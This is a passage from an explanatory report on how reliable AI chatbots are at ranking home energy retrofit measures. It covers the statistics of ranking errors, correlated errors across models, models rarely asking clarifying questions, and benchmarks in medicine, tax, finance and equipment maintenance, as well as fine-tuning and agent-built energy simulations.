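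A chatbot can reasonably move its estimate somewhat toward a number in the question. A contractor's quotation of $18,000, for example, is evidence about local prices, and a chatbot that ignored it would give worse advice. But an owner who asks "Is $18,000 a fair price?" can't tell whether the chatbot agrees because of other evidence or because of the number in the question. It is safer to ask for an estimate in a conversation that doesn't mention the quotation, then compare the two.

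## Why does an error that is harmless in a list matter in a ranking?

An owner can add a missing measure to a list or cross out an unsuitable one without making the other entries less useful. In a ranking, a mistake about one measure can put the wrong measure at the top. The worked examples below show how this happens, using made-up figures.

### Why lists tolerate mistakes

Suppose eight measures would suit a house, and a chatbot's answer has a 90% chance of including each one. If a second answer is independent of the first, the chance that both miss a particular measure is 10% × 10% = 1%, so the two lists together have a 99% chance of including it. The chance of finding all eight rises from 43% with one list to 92% with two.

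The combined list will also have more unsuitable entries, but these are easy to remove. A reviewer who sees that the walls are solid can strike out cavity wall insulation without knowing what it costs or how it compares with a heat pump.

Collecting more answers stops helping when they all miss a measure for the same reason. Suppose that 8 of the 10 percentage points of misses come from a cause that affects every answer, such as a feature of the house that the owner didn't mention. The probability that at least one of two answers includes the measure is then 0.92, and a hundred answers would not raise it.

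### Ranking two measures

Measure A costs $8,000 and saves $1,000 a year, so it pays for itself in 8 years. Measure B costs $5,000 and saves $500 a year, which takes 10 years. A chatbot that chooses by upfront cost, as most models did in the 400-house test, picks B even though A pays for itself sooner.

A chatbot that uses the right formula can still rank options in the wrong order if its inputs are inaccurate. If each estimate of a cost or saving is the true value multiplied by an independent lognormal error with a log standard deviation of 0.3, about two-thirds of estimates fall between 26% too low and 35% too high. Engineering predictions of savings often miss by more than that.

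The chance of a wrong order takes three steps to calculate:

1. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true paybacks: ln(10 ÷ 8) = 0.223.
2. Divide it by twice the error. The comparison involves four estimates (two costs and two savings), and four independent errors of equal size combine to √4, or 2, times one of them. Here that gives 0.223 ÷ 0.6 = 0.37.
3. Look up the result in the normal distribution. A normal variable falls more than 0.37 standard deviations below its mean about 35% of the time.

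| True paybacks | Error in each estimate | Log of the ratio | Divided by twice the error | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 10 years | 0.3 | 0.223 | 0.37 | 35% |
| 8 and 10 years | 0.1 | 0.223 | 1.12 | 13% |
| 8 and 16 years | 0.3 | 0.693 | 1.16 | 12% |

Lengthening the slower measure's payback from 10 to 16 years improves the chance of a correct ranking about as much as cutting the error by two-thirds. Rough estimates can therefore be enough to distinguish measures with short paybacks from those with long ones, even when they aren't enough to rank the ones with short paybacks.

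The payback figures are less reliable than the ranking. Errors in the cost and the saving combine, so the estimate for A would fall between 4 and 16 years nine times out of ten. If B really took 24 years to pay back, the chatbot would rank A first 97% of the time, but its figure for A would be just as unreliable.

The estimate for the top-ranked measure also tends to be too optimistic. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased, because an error in an option's favour helps it reach the top. Suppose six measures all pay for themselves in 8 years. With the same errors of 0.3, the top-ranked one would typically have an estimated payback of about 4.7 years. In a 2007 correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the expected shortfall shrinks as the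 options' true values move further apart.

### Errors that affect both measures

An error that affects both measures equally doesn't change their order. If A and B both save gas and the chatbot assumes a gas price that is 50% too high, the estimated savings become $1,500 and $750, and the payback periods become 5.3 and 6.7 years instead of 8 and 10. A is still first, but an owner who plans to sell in six years would wrongly expect to recover the cost of A before then.

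Energy modelers make use of this when they compare designs. According to Bemcyclopedia's *Accuracy and Uncertainty*, a wiki page on building energy modeling, an estimate of absolute consumption needs precise inputs. The comparison is less sensitive to assumptions, as long as they are consistent across the designs.

But a shared input doesn't always affect both measures equally. Suppose A is a heat pump that saves $2,000 of gas a year but uses $1,000 of extra electricity, for the same net saving of $1,000. B is insulation that saves $500 of gas a year. If the chatbot's gas price is 20% too low, A appears to save $600 and B $400. The estimated paybacks are then 13.3 and 12.5 years, so the wrong gas price reverses the ranking.

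### Asking again, or asking another chatbot

Averaging several estimates reduces independent errors. Averaging nine independent answers would cut an error of 0.3 to 0.1, and the chance of putting B ahead of A from 35% to 13%. But different models often make the same mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared numerical forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human range comes from separate research and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. If errors in retrofit estimates were correlated at 0.77, averaging three models would reduce an error of 0.3 only to about 0.28. Even averaging an unlimited number of models would cut the chance of a wrong order only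 from 35% to 34%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help, but it would help a user who doesn't know which model is best, because the average model scored only about 75%.

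Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers.

Even when a single model answers the same question many times, a right answer is more likely to appear among its attempts than to be chosen from them. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) analyzed up to 10,000 attempts per problem by a small model on grade-school math. The right answer eventually appeared for practically every problem, but the most common answer was right only 87% of the time. *ScaleDiag* (2026) found a similar gap when models had to locate an item on a computer screen. At least one of eight attempts was right in a share of cases 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points higher than the accuracy of a single attempt, but choosing the most central of the eight changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points.

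A list only has to include a good measure somewhere, because a person will review the entries. A ranking has to identify the best measure, and taking a vote among answers can't do that when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

### When a wrong order costs little

A mistake is most likely when the options are nearly equal, but then it hardly matters. In this table, A's payback stays at 8 years and the error at 0.3. The last column multiplies the chance of a mistake by the loss it would cause.

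| B's true payback | Chance of choosing B by mistake | Extra years if that happens | Average extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 years | 48% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 years | 35% | 2 | 0.7 |
| 16 years | 12% | 8 | 1.0 |
| 24 years | 3% | 16 | 0.5 |

Ranking errors are most expensive on average when the difference between two measures is moderate, because it is large enough to matter but still easy to miss. When two measures are within a few months of each other, the owner can choose on comfort, noise or convenience instead.

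Order also matters less to an owner who will do both jobs anyway. If they do B first and A a year later, they lose about $500 in savings. An owner who can afford only one job bears the full cost of the wrong choice.

### What a better model can fix

Some mistakes come from the model and others from missing facts about the house or its owner.

| Problem | Example | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
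| Arithmetic | $12,000 ÷ $800 a year comes out as 12 years | A code tool or a more capable model |
| Forgotten rule | The chatbot ranks by upfront cost when the owner asked about payback | A more capable model |
| Fact that the owner knows | Last year's gas bill, or a plan to sell soon | A question to the owner |
| Local price | What an installer would charge for this job | A quotation |
| Fact that nobody has checked | Whether the wall cavities are already full | An inspection |

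Missing facts limit a model's accuracy, however well it reasons. Suppose that 60% of the houses matching an owner's description have empty wall cavities, which makes wall insulation the best measure, while the other 40% have full cavities and should start with the attic. Given only the description, even a perfect model would recommend wall insulation every time and be wrong for 40% of the houses.

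In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models logic problems with some facts removed and let the models ask for them. The models solved the problems correctly when the researchers supplied all the missing facts, so the failures came from not getting the facts rather than from poor reasoning.

### Do chatbots ask for missing information?

A chatbot could partly overcome this limit by asking the owner for a gas bill or a budget before it answers. In the Oslo study, ChatGPT did this in one of its ten 2023 answers to the prompt about life cycle cost. Larger tests also suggest that chatbots usually answer without asking.

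In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took 250 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. The first obscured what the user wanted done, and the second also left out details such as a budget. GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 1.6% of the first versions and 10.8% of the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 8.8% and 8.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 2.4% and 3.6%.

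The researchers then tried to make a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more often:

| Version of the model | Asked when the goal was unclear | Asked when details were missing too | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt that encouraged questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After special training | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt seems to have made the model ask more questions without making it better at noticing gaps, because it asked questions roughly as often when nothing was missing as when something was. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless take the prompt's effect as evidence that the model already had the ability to ask. An owner who adds "ask me questions first" will probably get some questions, but perhaps not the important ones. The training worked much better, although the test used a simulated user who answered every relevant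 question, which real owners can't always do.

Newer models ask clarifying questions somewhat more, but often about things the user has already said. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested models that operate a computer for a simulated user. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions asked across all models and tasks, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out.

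Chatbots look better in medical consultations, where asking about the patient's history is routine. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 recent models on how much of the relevant history their conversations covered, and the scores ranged from about 40 to 62 out of 100. GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 for meeting the needs that patients expressed but only 41 for coverage, so a chatbot can respond well to what a person says and still miss relevant facts they don't mention. All 20 models covered more when the simulated patient was well informed and forthcoming than when the patient was private and in a hurry. A homeowner who doesn't know which facts matter is similar to the second patient.

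Models seem to notice some of the gaps they don't ask about. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that older models often labeled 60 to 80% of ambiguous questions correctly when told to judge them, but asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time when told to answer. The labeling scores overstate the models' awareness, because many of them also labeled clear questions as ambiguous. Supplying relevant documents made the models even less likely to ask. In the logic problems, Huang and colleagues found that models nearly always recognized that something was missing but underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high, and they often stopped asking too early.

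A chatbot that can search the web still needs to ask the user for missing details. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from requests to three research agents, which are systems that run many searches and write a long report. The agents mostly didn't detect that details were missing, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their reports met the original need less well, but the citations supported the claims about as often as before. An owner who leaves out details could therefore get a well-sourced report about a different kind of house.

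*AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out tasks, estimates that giving agents the information they ask for would raise their success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal is missing or unclear. It would do much less to stop them from breaking constraints, such as a limit the user had set.

The owner can also check whether a missing fact matters. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) separates uncertainty caused by an incomplete question from uncertainty caused by the model, using an LLM to write several possible clarifications of each question. The owner can do a rough version by asking for a ranking several times with "the wall cavities are empty" in the description and several times with "the wall cavities are full". If the top measure changes only when the description does, it is worth having the walls inspected before paying for any measure.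 If it changes even when the description stays the same, the ranking is unreliable whether the cavities are empty or full.

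## Does the pattern hold in other fields and with newer models?

In tests in medicine, tax, personal finance and equipment maintenance, chatbots also do better on general or partial answers than on an exact number or the best choice. Newer models calculate very well when they have all the facts and rules. Their scores have risen much less on a test of maintenance decisions, and even a better model won't have the facts an owner leaves out.

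### Medical calculations

Doctors use standard formulas, called clinical calculators, to turn a patient's measurements into a risk score or a dose. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLMs could do this from a written patient note. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, includes a version of this test with 1,100 questions, 20 for each of 55 calculators. Some calculators add up points for the criteria a patient meets, and the model's total must be exactly right. Others use an equation, and the model's answer must be within 5% of the reference answer.

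One well-known equation estimates how fast a man's kidneys clear waste, which affects the dose of many drugs:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

For a 60-year-old who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL, the result is 80 mL per minute, so any answer from 76 to 84 would pass. A model that took a weight of 80 kg from an earlier hospital stay would get 89 and fail. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found that models sometimes take values from the wrong visit.

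Published scores on the test were low. GPT-4 got 50.9% in 2024, and the later Claude Opus 4.5 61.3% with long reasoning and a Python tool. Krohn-Grimberghe suspected that the models mainly had trouble remembering formulas, which a doctor would look up, and added the right formula to each prompt. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Step-by-step guidance added only another half a percentage point. A related model, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 questions. Both models could run Python, and GLM-4.6V may have done so without being told to, which would explain its higher starting score.

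Krohn-Grimberghe then gave the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong to GPT-5.2, a stronger model with search and tools, which solved 140 of them. If GPT-5.2 had also solved the 902 that GLM-4.6V got right, its overall score would have been (902 + 140) ÷ 1,100, or 94.7%. Krohn-Grimberghe calls this a conservative upper bound, but it is an estimate because GPT-5.2 was not tested on those 902 questions and might have missed a few.

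Some of the remaining mistakes were in the test. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the programs that produced the reference answers. In one program, a misspelled variable name meant that patients got no points for liver disease, so a model that added the points correctly would have been marked wrong. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) introduced a larger successor to the test, with more than 700 kinds of calculation.

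These results are encouraging for calculation, but the patient note already contained the measurements, which are usually missing for a retrofit. The models lacked a published formula, which anyone can add to the prompt.

### Income tax returns

Preparing a tax return tests both calculation and knowledge of the rules. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 51 invented US federal returns for fairly simple situations. Tax specialists wrote the returns, and a conventional tax program checked the reference answers. The models received every fact they needed about the taxpayer. A return counted as correct only if every line the researchers checked was correct.

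Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, used a version for the 2025 tax year to test newer models, with and without web search:

| Model | Tax year | Web search | Whole returns right | Every line within $5 | Single lines right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2024 | No | 27% | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2024 | No | 32% | 52% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2025 | No | 40% | 50% | 84% |
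| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2025 | Yes | 48% | 64% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2025 | No | 40% | 50% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2025 | Yes | 64% | 76% | 89% |
| GPT-6 | 2025 | No | 38% | 54% | 83% |
| GPT-6 | 2025 | Yes | 66% | 78% | 89% |

All the models did far better on single lines than on whole returns, because later lines depend on earlier ones. The errors also cluster in particular returns. If a return had 20 lines and each had an independent 83% chance of being right, only about 2% of returns would be fully right. GPT-6 got 38% fully right without search, so it must have made several mistakes on some of the others.

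Some of the mistakes were tiny. In one 2024 return, Claude Opus 4 calculated the tax on $26,000 for a head of household from the tax brackets:

(16,550 × 10%) + (9,450 × 12%) = $2,789

The official instructions require filers to use a lookup table for incomes under $100,000. The table gives $2,792 for any income from $26,000 up to $26,050, which is the tax on the middle of that band. An error of $3 wouldn't matter to someone planning a budget, but it makes the return wrong. The models also made more serious mistakes. They often failed on credits with complicated eligibility rules, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong federal poverty level in one return, which led to further errors later in the form.

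The newer models' lead without search is smaller than it looks. With about 50 returns, each 2026 score has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so 40% is not clearly better than 32%. The 2025 tax year may also have been harder because it brought new rules, such as a higher limit on the state and local tax deduction. Bock and colleagues tested only models whose training data extended into 2025, so those models could have learned the 2024 tax rules.

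Search raised GPT-6's score by 28 points, which suggests that the model had lacked some of the rules. But Han and colleagues say the version without search also used the tax instructions, so search may instead have helped the model find a particular table or check its reading of a rule.

### The September 2026 report on financial advice

In September 2026, articles such as Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reported that chatbots get most financial questions wrong. The figure comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, asked 18 models 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings, and repeated each question five times. The average leaves out one model that had since been retired. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the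 time, study finds*, gives these results:

| Models and questions | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| All current models, all questions | 43% |
| All current models, easiest questions (no calculation) | 54% |
| All current models, hard questions (several tax rules and exact figures) | 12% |
| Free models, all questions | 37% |
| Paid models, all questions | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, all questions | 61% |
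| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, hard questions | 33% |

Many of the failed answers were incomplete rather than wrong. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Of the failures, 18.4% left out a figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in other ways. Together these made up about 32% of all answers, and the average pass rate would have been about 75% if Saturn had accepted them. An omission can still be serious, because missing a tax deadline may cost as much as getting the tax wrong.

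Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about one in 29 of all answers, and some could be expensive. According to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese article based on the Financial Times's coverage, one model claimed that borrowers could stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad. Claude Haiku 4.5's wrong explanation of a pension rule could have cost the user £17,500 in tax.

All-or-nothing marking also exaggerates the gap between easy and hard questions, because hard questions probably require more items. If each item had an 81% chance of being right, an answer that needed three items would pass 53% of the time, and one that needed ten would pass 12% of the time. Those rates are close to Saturn's averages for easy and hard questions, so the models may not have been much worse at each part of a hard question. But for someone who acts on the whole answer, the relevant figure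 is the lower pass rate for the whole answer.

Saturn has a commercial reason to show that general-purpose chatbots are unreliable. Its public summary gives no score for human advisers on the same questions and doesn't mention whether the chatbots could search the web. The study is good evidence that chatbots often give incomplete financial answers, but it doesn't show that most of what they write about money is false.

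### Following a chatbot's advice for a lifetime

Researchers at MIT and Stanford tested whether chatbots' financial advice would make people better off. According to MIT Sloan, they asked 1,000 adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, then gave the requests to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. They simulated people following the advice from age 22 to 89, asking the chatbot for new advice as their circumstances changed. The reference answer came from an economic model of how incomes, jobs, investments and taxes usually develop.

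The general direction of the advice was good. Taha Choukhmane, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (*AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, 2026) that the chatbots tended to push people to save more, invest more in shares and take less risk as they got older. The chatbots did worse when circumstances changed, and Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that they had trouble adjusting a person's spending after a job loss. They also told retired people to spend their savings too slowly, often because they followed a common rule of thumb of withdrawing 3 to 4% a year. Most models in the 400-house test took a similar shortcut when they chose the cheapest package.

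The quality of the financial advice depended on the prompt. People who knew less about finance wrote prompts with less information. Prompts from people with more financial knowledge, or more experience with AI, led to greater simulated wealth, according to MIT Sloan (2026). More structured prompts also improved the advice, though the chatbots still adjusted investments too rarely.

*ChatGPT Sounds Great at Money Advice. That's the Problem* (Jain, 2026) shows how one missing fact can change the answer. A 63-year-old asks when to start taking Social Security, and the chatbot recommends starting now without knowing that her husband is younger and in poor health, which could make a different date better. Jain, a finance professor, argues that chatbots are good at explaining general topics, such as compound interest, and weakest on rare decisions that depend on details they never asked about.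 This is an opinion, not a measurement, but the simulation supports the part about missing details.

### Choosing repairs for building equipment

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these tests to building retrofit. It covers air handling units, chillers, boilers and other equipment. In many large buildings, a monitoring system raises an alert when sensor readings meet a rule, such as a temperature above 80°F for two hours. A technician then has to decide what to check for, such as a blocked valve or a slipping belt. *DiagnosticIQ* turns 118 rules written by engineers into 6,690 multiple-choice questions, with the actions the engineers had attached to each rule as the reference answers.

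Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.6%, GPT-5.4 73.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.7%, averaged across types of equipment. Most of the questions had four options, so random guessing would score about 25% on them. Nine engineering practitioners averaged 45% on a small sample, so the questions are hard for people without specialist knowledge of the equipment. With ten options instead of four, Claude's score fell to 59.8%.

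Most questions asked for the most relevant action, and the rest asked which action did not fit the alert. Picking out the unsuitable action, which is similar to reviewing a list, was easier. Mistral Large, for example, scored 71.0% on those questions and 63.9% on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the number of options varied in the questions about unsuitable actions, which changes the score expected from guessing.

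**Accuracy and savings.** For each model, the researchers added up the savings that experts had estimated for the rules it answered correctly. Gemini had the highest total, $3.13–4.82 million, although Claude was more accurate.

Suppose, for example, that one fault costs $50,000 and nine others cost $1,000 each. A model that gets only the nine small ones right is 90% accurate and saves $9,000, while a model that gets only the large one right is 10% accurate and saves $50,000. Top-1 accuracy in the retrofit test has the same weakness, because it gives every case equal weight.

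The test can't distinguish the three leading models on accuracy because it has too few independent cases. Models tend to get questions from the same rule right or wrong together, so De Silva and colleagues estimate that there are only about 130. The savings are estimates, and nobody measured them after a repair.

**Ignoring a changed condition.** In another version, the researchers reversed the comparisons in each rule, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added the option "None of the above". The original action no longer followed from the alert. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose it 63% of the time, and none of the eight models tested chose "None of the above" on more than 24% of the questions. The models seem to have responded to the general form of a rule without checking its condition. A chatbot that recommends a heat pump regardless of the price of gas makes a similar mistake.

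Each extra calculation or comparison in a question also cut Claude Opus 4.6's odds of a right answer by 47%, which would lower a 75% chance to about 61%. But accuracy was higher when the rule had more clauses, perhaps because they gave the model more to recognize.

### How much have newer models improved?

On these tests, the gains between older and newer models are modest when the model gets no extra help:

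| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical calculations | GPT-4: 51% | Claude Opus 4.5: 61% | The later model had a Python tool |
| Whole tax returns | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 32% | Claude Opus 5.5: 40% | Different tax year |
| Maintenance, four options | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 71% | Claude Opus 4.6: 74% | None |
| Maintenance, ten options | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 57% | Claude Opus 4.6: 60% | None |

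The maintenance comparison is the cleanest comparison of older and newer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, like the newest models in the 400-house test. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, the best score had risen by only about three points, a gain within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.8 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

De Silva and colleagues conclude that progress on this task has stalled. They note that the top score on their test rose by 8.2 points from OpenAI's o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, while the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, rose by 19.4 points from o1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. But with ten options, the score rose from 25% for o1 to 60% for Claude Opus 4.6, so "stalled" describes the period since February 2025 better than the whole period. Claude Opus 4.6 is also no longer current.

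Progress is much faster on tasks with checkable answers. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, measures this progress with a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, most of which involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

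An energy calculation for a fully described house is more like METR's tasks than a typical homeowner's question is, because it has defined inputs and a program can check the result.

### Are the retrofit results out of date?

The models in the 400-house test are nearly two years old, and a current chatbot would probably beat their 11% top-1 score for payback. Many of their mistakes came from weak reasoning, such as ignoring the savings. Given the same descriptions, a current chatbot with tools could look up local energy prices, estimate each home's energy use with a simulation and calculate the payback of every package.

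The medical and tax results support this view. Adding a formula to the prompt fixed most of the medical failures, and a stronger model with tools solved most of the rest. In tax, Han and colleagues had GPT-6 turn the official forms into a program, which completed every test return correctly after automatic checks and repairs. Low scores can also come from faults in a test, such as the wrong reference answers in MedCalc-Bench or Saturn's all-or-nothing marking, so a chatbot that scores poorly may be more useful than its score suggests.

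However, the medical and tax tests gave the model all the facts. The patient's laboratory results were in the note, and Bock and colleagues assumed that somebody had already collected the taxpayer's documents and entered them correctly. A homeowner usually asks for a payback period before anyone has collected the equivalent facts about the house. In the financial simulation, where ordinary people wrote the prompts, much newer models still gave better advice to people who supplied more information. Search helped GPT-6 with tax because the rules are public, unlike most details of a particular house.

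Neither explanation fully accounts for the maintenance results. Missing facts can't explain why models kept the old answer after the researchers reversed the condition, because the new condition was in the prompt. Models released a year after those in the 400-house test still made this mistake, so using a newer model doesn't necessarily prevent it. Removing a short description of the equipment lowered accuracy by 8.6–10.2% in three models, so facts mattered too. Models released since then may no longer have the problem, but their gains in software and mathematics aren't enough to show this.

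The poor payback scores are therefore probably out of date for chatbots given a detailed description and good tools. They may still be a fair guide to what an owner gets from a short question. Curcio's 2026 test on New York audits is more recent, but it scored lists of measures, not payback periods.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the 400-house test with old and new models and two versions of each prompt. The short version would contain only what an owner might type, such as the house's age, size and location. The long version would add insulation levels, local prices and last year's energy bills. If the new models did much better only with the long version, missing facts would be the main limit. If they did much better with both, weak reasoning in the older models would explain more of the original result. A third version could change one important fact, such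 as the price of gas, to check whether the recommendation changes when it should.

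## What do retrieval, calculation tools and specialised training improve?

Specialised training and calculation tools can correct a chatbot's method, and retrieval can give it facts that somebody has written down. None of them can supply an unrecorded fact about a house. How much each one helps therefore depends on whether the chatbot's error came from a poor method or missing information.

### Training a model on simulated homes

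Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples from one field. Shu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight LLM with about 8 billion parameters, to recommend home retrofits. They used EnergyPlus to simulate nine measures, including wall insulation, solar panels and new lighting, on homes from ResStock. Each of the 536,416 training examples paired a plain description of a home with either the three measures that cut carbon dioxide most or the three with the shortest discounted payback. The descriptions used 21 facts that owners usually know, and the researchers varied the wording with 14 templates. The 400 houses in the test also came from ResStock.

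The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction to it. If W is a table of the model's weights, the fine-tuned model uses:

W + (α/r) × B × A

A and B are much smaller tables than W. The number r, here 16, sets their size, and α, here 32, sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,000 by 4,000 weights, A and B together have 2 × 16 × 4,000 = 128,000 entries, compared with 16 million in W. That helps explain why a single graphics processor was enough for the training.

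The test used 2,000 other homes. For each aim the model suggested three measures, and the answer counted as a hit if the best measure in the simulation was among them. In a second version, the researchers hid up to 40% of the facts, but always kept basic ones such as building type, floor area and age.

| Aim | Description of the home | Hits before training | Hits after training |
|---|---|---|---|
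| Largest CO₂ cut | Full | 79.3% | 98.9% |
| Largest CO₂ cut | Partial | 82.4% | 98.5% |
| Shortest discounted payback | Full | 49.8% | 93.3% |
| Shortest discounted payback | Partial | 64.8% | 93.2% |

Three random picks from nine measures would include the best one 33% of the time. Naming the same measures for every home would probably do much better, because the same few rank highest in most homes. Solar panels, water heaters, and heating and cooling equipment made up about 70% of the top-three places for carbon. If they made up the same share of first places, always naming those three would score about 70%. By the same reasoning, always naming lighting and solar panels would score about 67% for payback, well above the untrained model. The fine-tuned model beat both estimates by more than 25 points, so it seems to have learned more than which measures usually rank highest.

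The results have several limits:

- **The test homes came from the same simulated stock as the training homes.** The scores show that the model can imitate the simulation, including its optimistic assumptions. Shu and colleagues chose an upper-bound level of performance for each measure, and their air sealing removes 92% of a home's leakage area, compared with 30% in the 400-house test.
- **Fewer answers were readable after training.** The scores cover only answers that a program could parse, and the fine-tuned model made more formatting errors than the original. If 1,800 of the 2,000 answers were readable, for example, a 93.3% hit rate would mean a hit for only 84% of all the homes.
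- **Nobody scored the figures.** The model also predicts costs, savings and payback periods. The paper describes its estimates as calibrated, but the reported evaluation covers only the choice of measures.
- **The comparison was with a small untrained model.** It doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model would beat a leading commercial chatbot with a code tool.

A fine-tuned model also relies on prices from the time of its training. In this dataset, new lighting for a 140 m² home costs about $157, while solar panels on a 100 m² roof cost about $18,200. If the price of panels fell by half, the model would keep ranking them at the old price until somebody retrained it. Shu and colleagues suggest adding retrieval so the model can look up current energy prices and product details.

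### Using agents to build and run a simulation

Another remedy is to have the LLM set up an energy simulation and take the numbers from that. Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Automated building energy modeling for energy retrofits*, describe a system called Data2BEM that does this with four agents, each an LLM with its own role. One finds information, one writes code, one reviews the work and one analyzes the results. The researchers applied it to an office building at the University of Cambridge, in four stages:

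1. **Geometry.** The first agent extracts the outline of each floor from architectural drawings, and the second writes code that turns the outlines into walls, floors, roofs and windows. The agents take insulation values from the design documents.
2. **Settings.** The agents add the heating system, occupancy, lighting, equipment and weather. In this building they found, among other things, a 240 kW gas boiler and 73 office occupants.
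3. **Calibration.** A search program adjusts ten uncertain inputs within ranges set by the user, such as a thermostat setting between 18 and 24°C, until the simulated heating matches the measured heating.
4. **Retrofit.** The agents replace the boiler with a heat pump, run EnergyPlus again and compare the annual costs.

Lu and colleagues compared the calibrated model with the building's measured heating, using two standard scores:

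NMBE = sum of (simulated − measured) ÷ (n × average measured)

CV-RMSE = √(average of (simulated − measured)²) ÷ average measured

Here n is the number of measurements. The NMBE measures how far a model is too high or too low overall, while the CV-RMSE also includes errors that cancel out in the NMBE. If a building used 100 units of heat in one month and 50 in the next, and the model predicts 90 and 60, the NMBE is zero but the CV-RMSE is 13%. Data2BEM's model had an NMBE of 2.91% and a CV-RMSE of 13.9%, which met ASHRAE's accuracy benchmarks.

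This is much better evidence than agreement with another simulation, but the search had adjusted the inputs to produce that match. Different combinations of inputs can give the same heating bill, for instance a warmer thermostat setting with less air leakage. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the individual inputs are right, and the savings from a retrofit depend on them.

Data2BEM took 48 minutes to do a job that took a modeler with more than four years of experience about 8 hours and one with six months of experience about 32. Lu and colleagues compared the people with the system only on time, so the study can't show which model was most accurate. It also covers just one building, with detailed drawings, design documents and sensor data, and few homeowners have any of these.

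### How a wrong input passes through a correct calculation

In the Cambridge example, the heat pump cut annual energy costs from £16,164 to £9,026, a saving of 44%. That result depends on the heat pump's coefficient of performance (COP), the units of heat it delivers for each unit of electricity, which the user entered as 3.5. If the real average were 2.5, the pump would need 1.4 times as much electricity and cost about £12,637 a year to run. The saving would fall to 22%, although every step of the calculation would still be correct.

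The requested COP of 3.5 may be too high, because the building's heating system uses water at 75°C and heat pumps generally become less efficient as the water they supply gets hotter. The reviewing agent can check that the code uses the requested COP, but that check doesn't show whether the value is realistic.

Energy prices matter as much. With a boiler efficiency of 90% and a COP of 3.5, the reported costs imply that electricity was about 2.2 times as expensive as gas per unit of energy. If electricity were four times as expensive, the heat pump would cost slightly more to run than the boiler. Calibration against the building's energy bills can't catch either problem, because the building doesn't have a heat pump yet.

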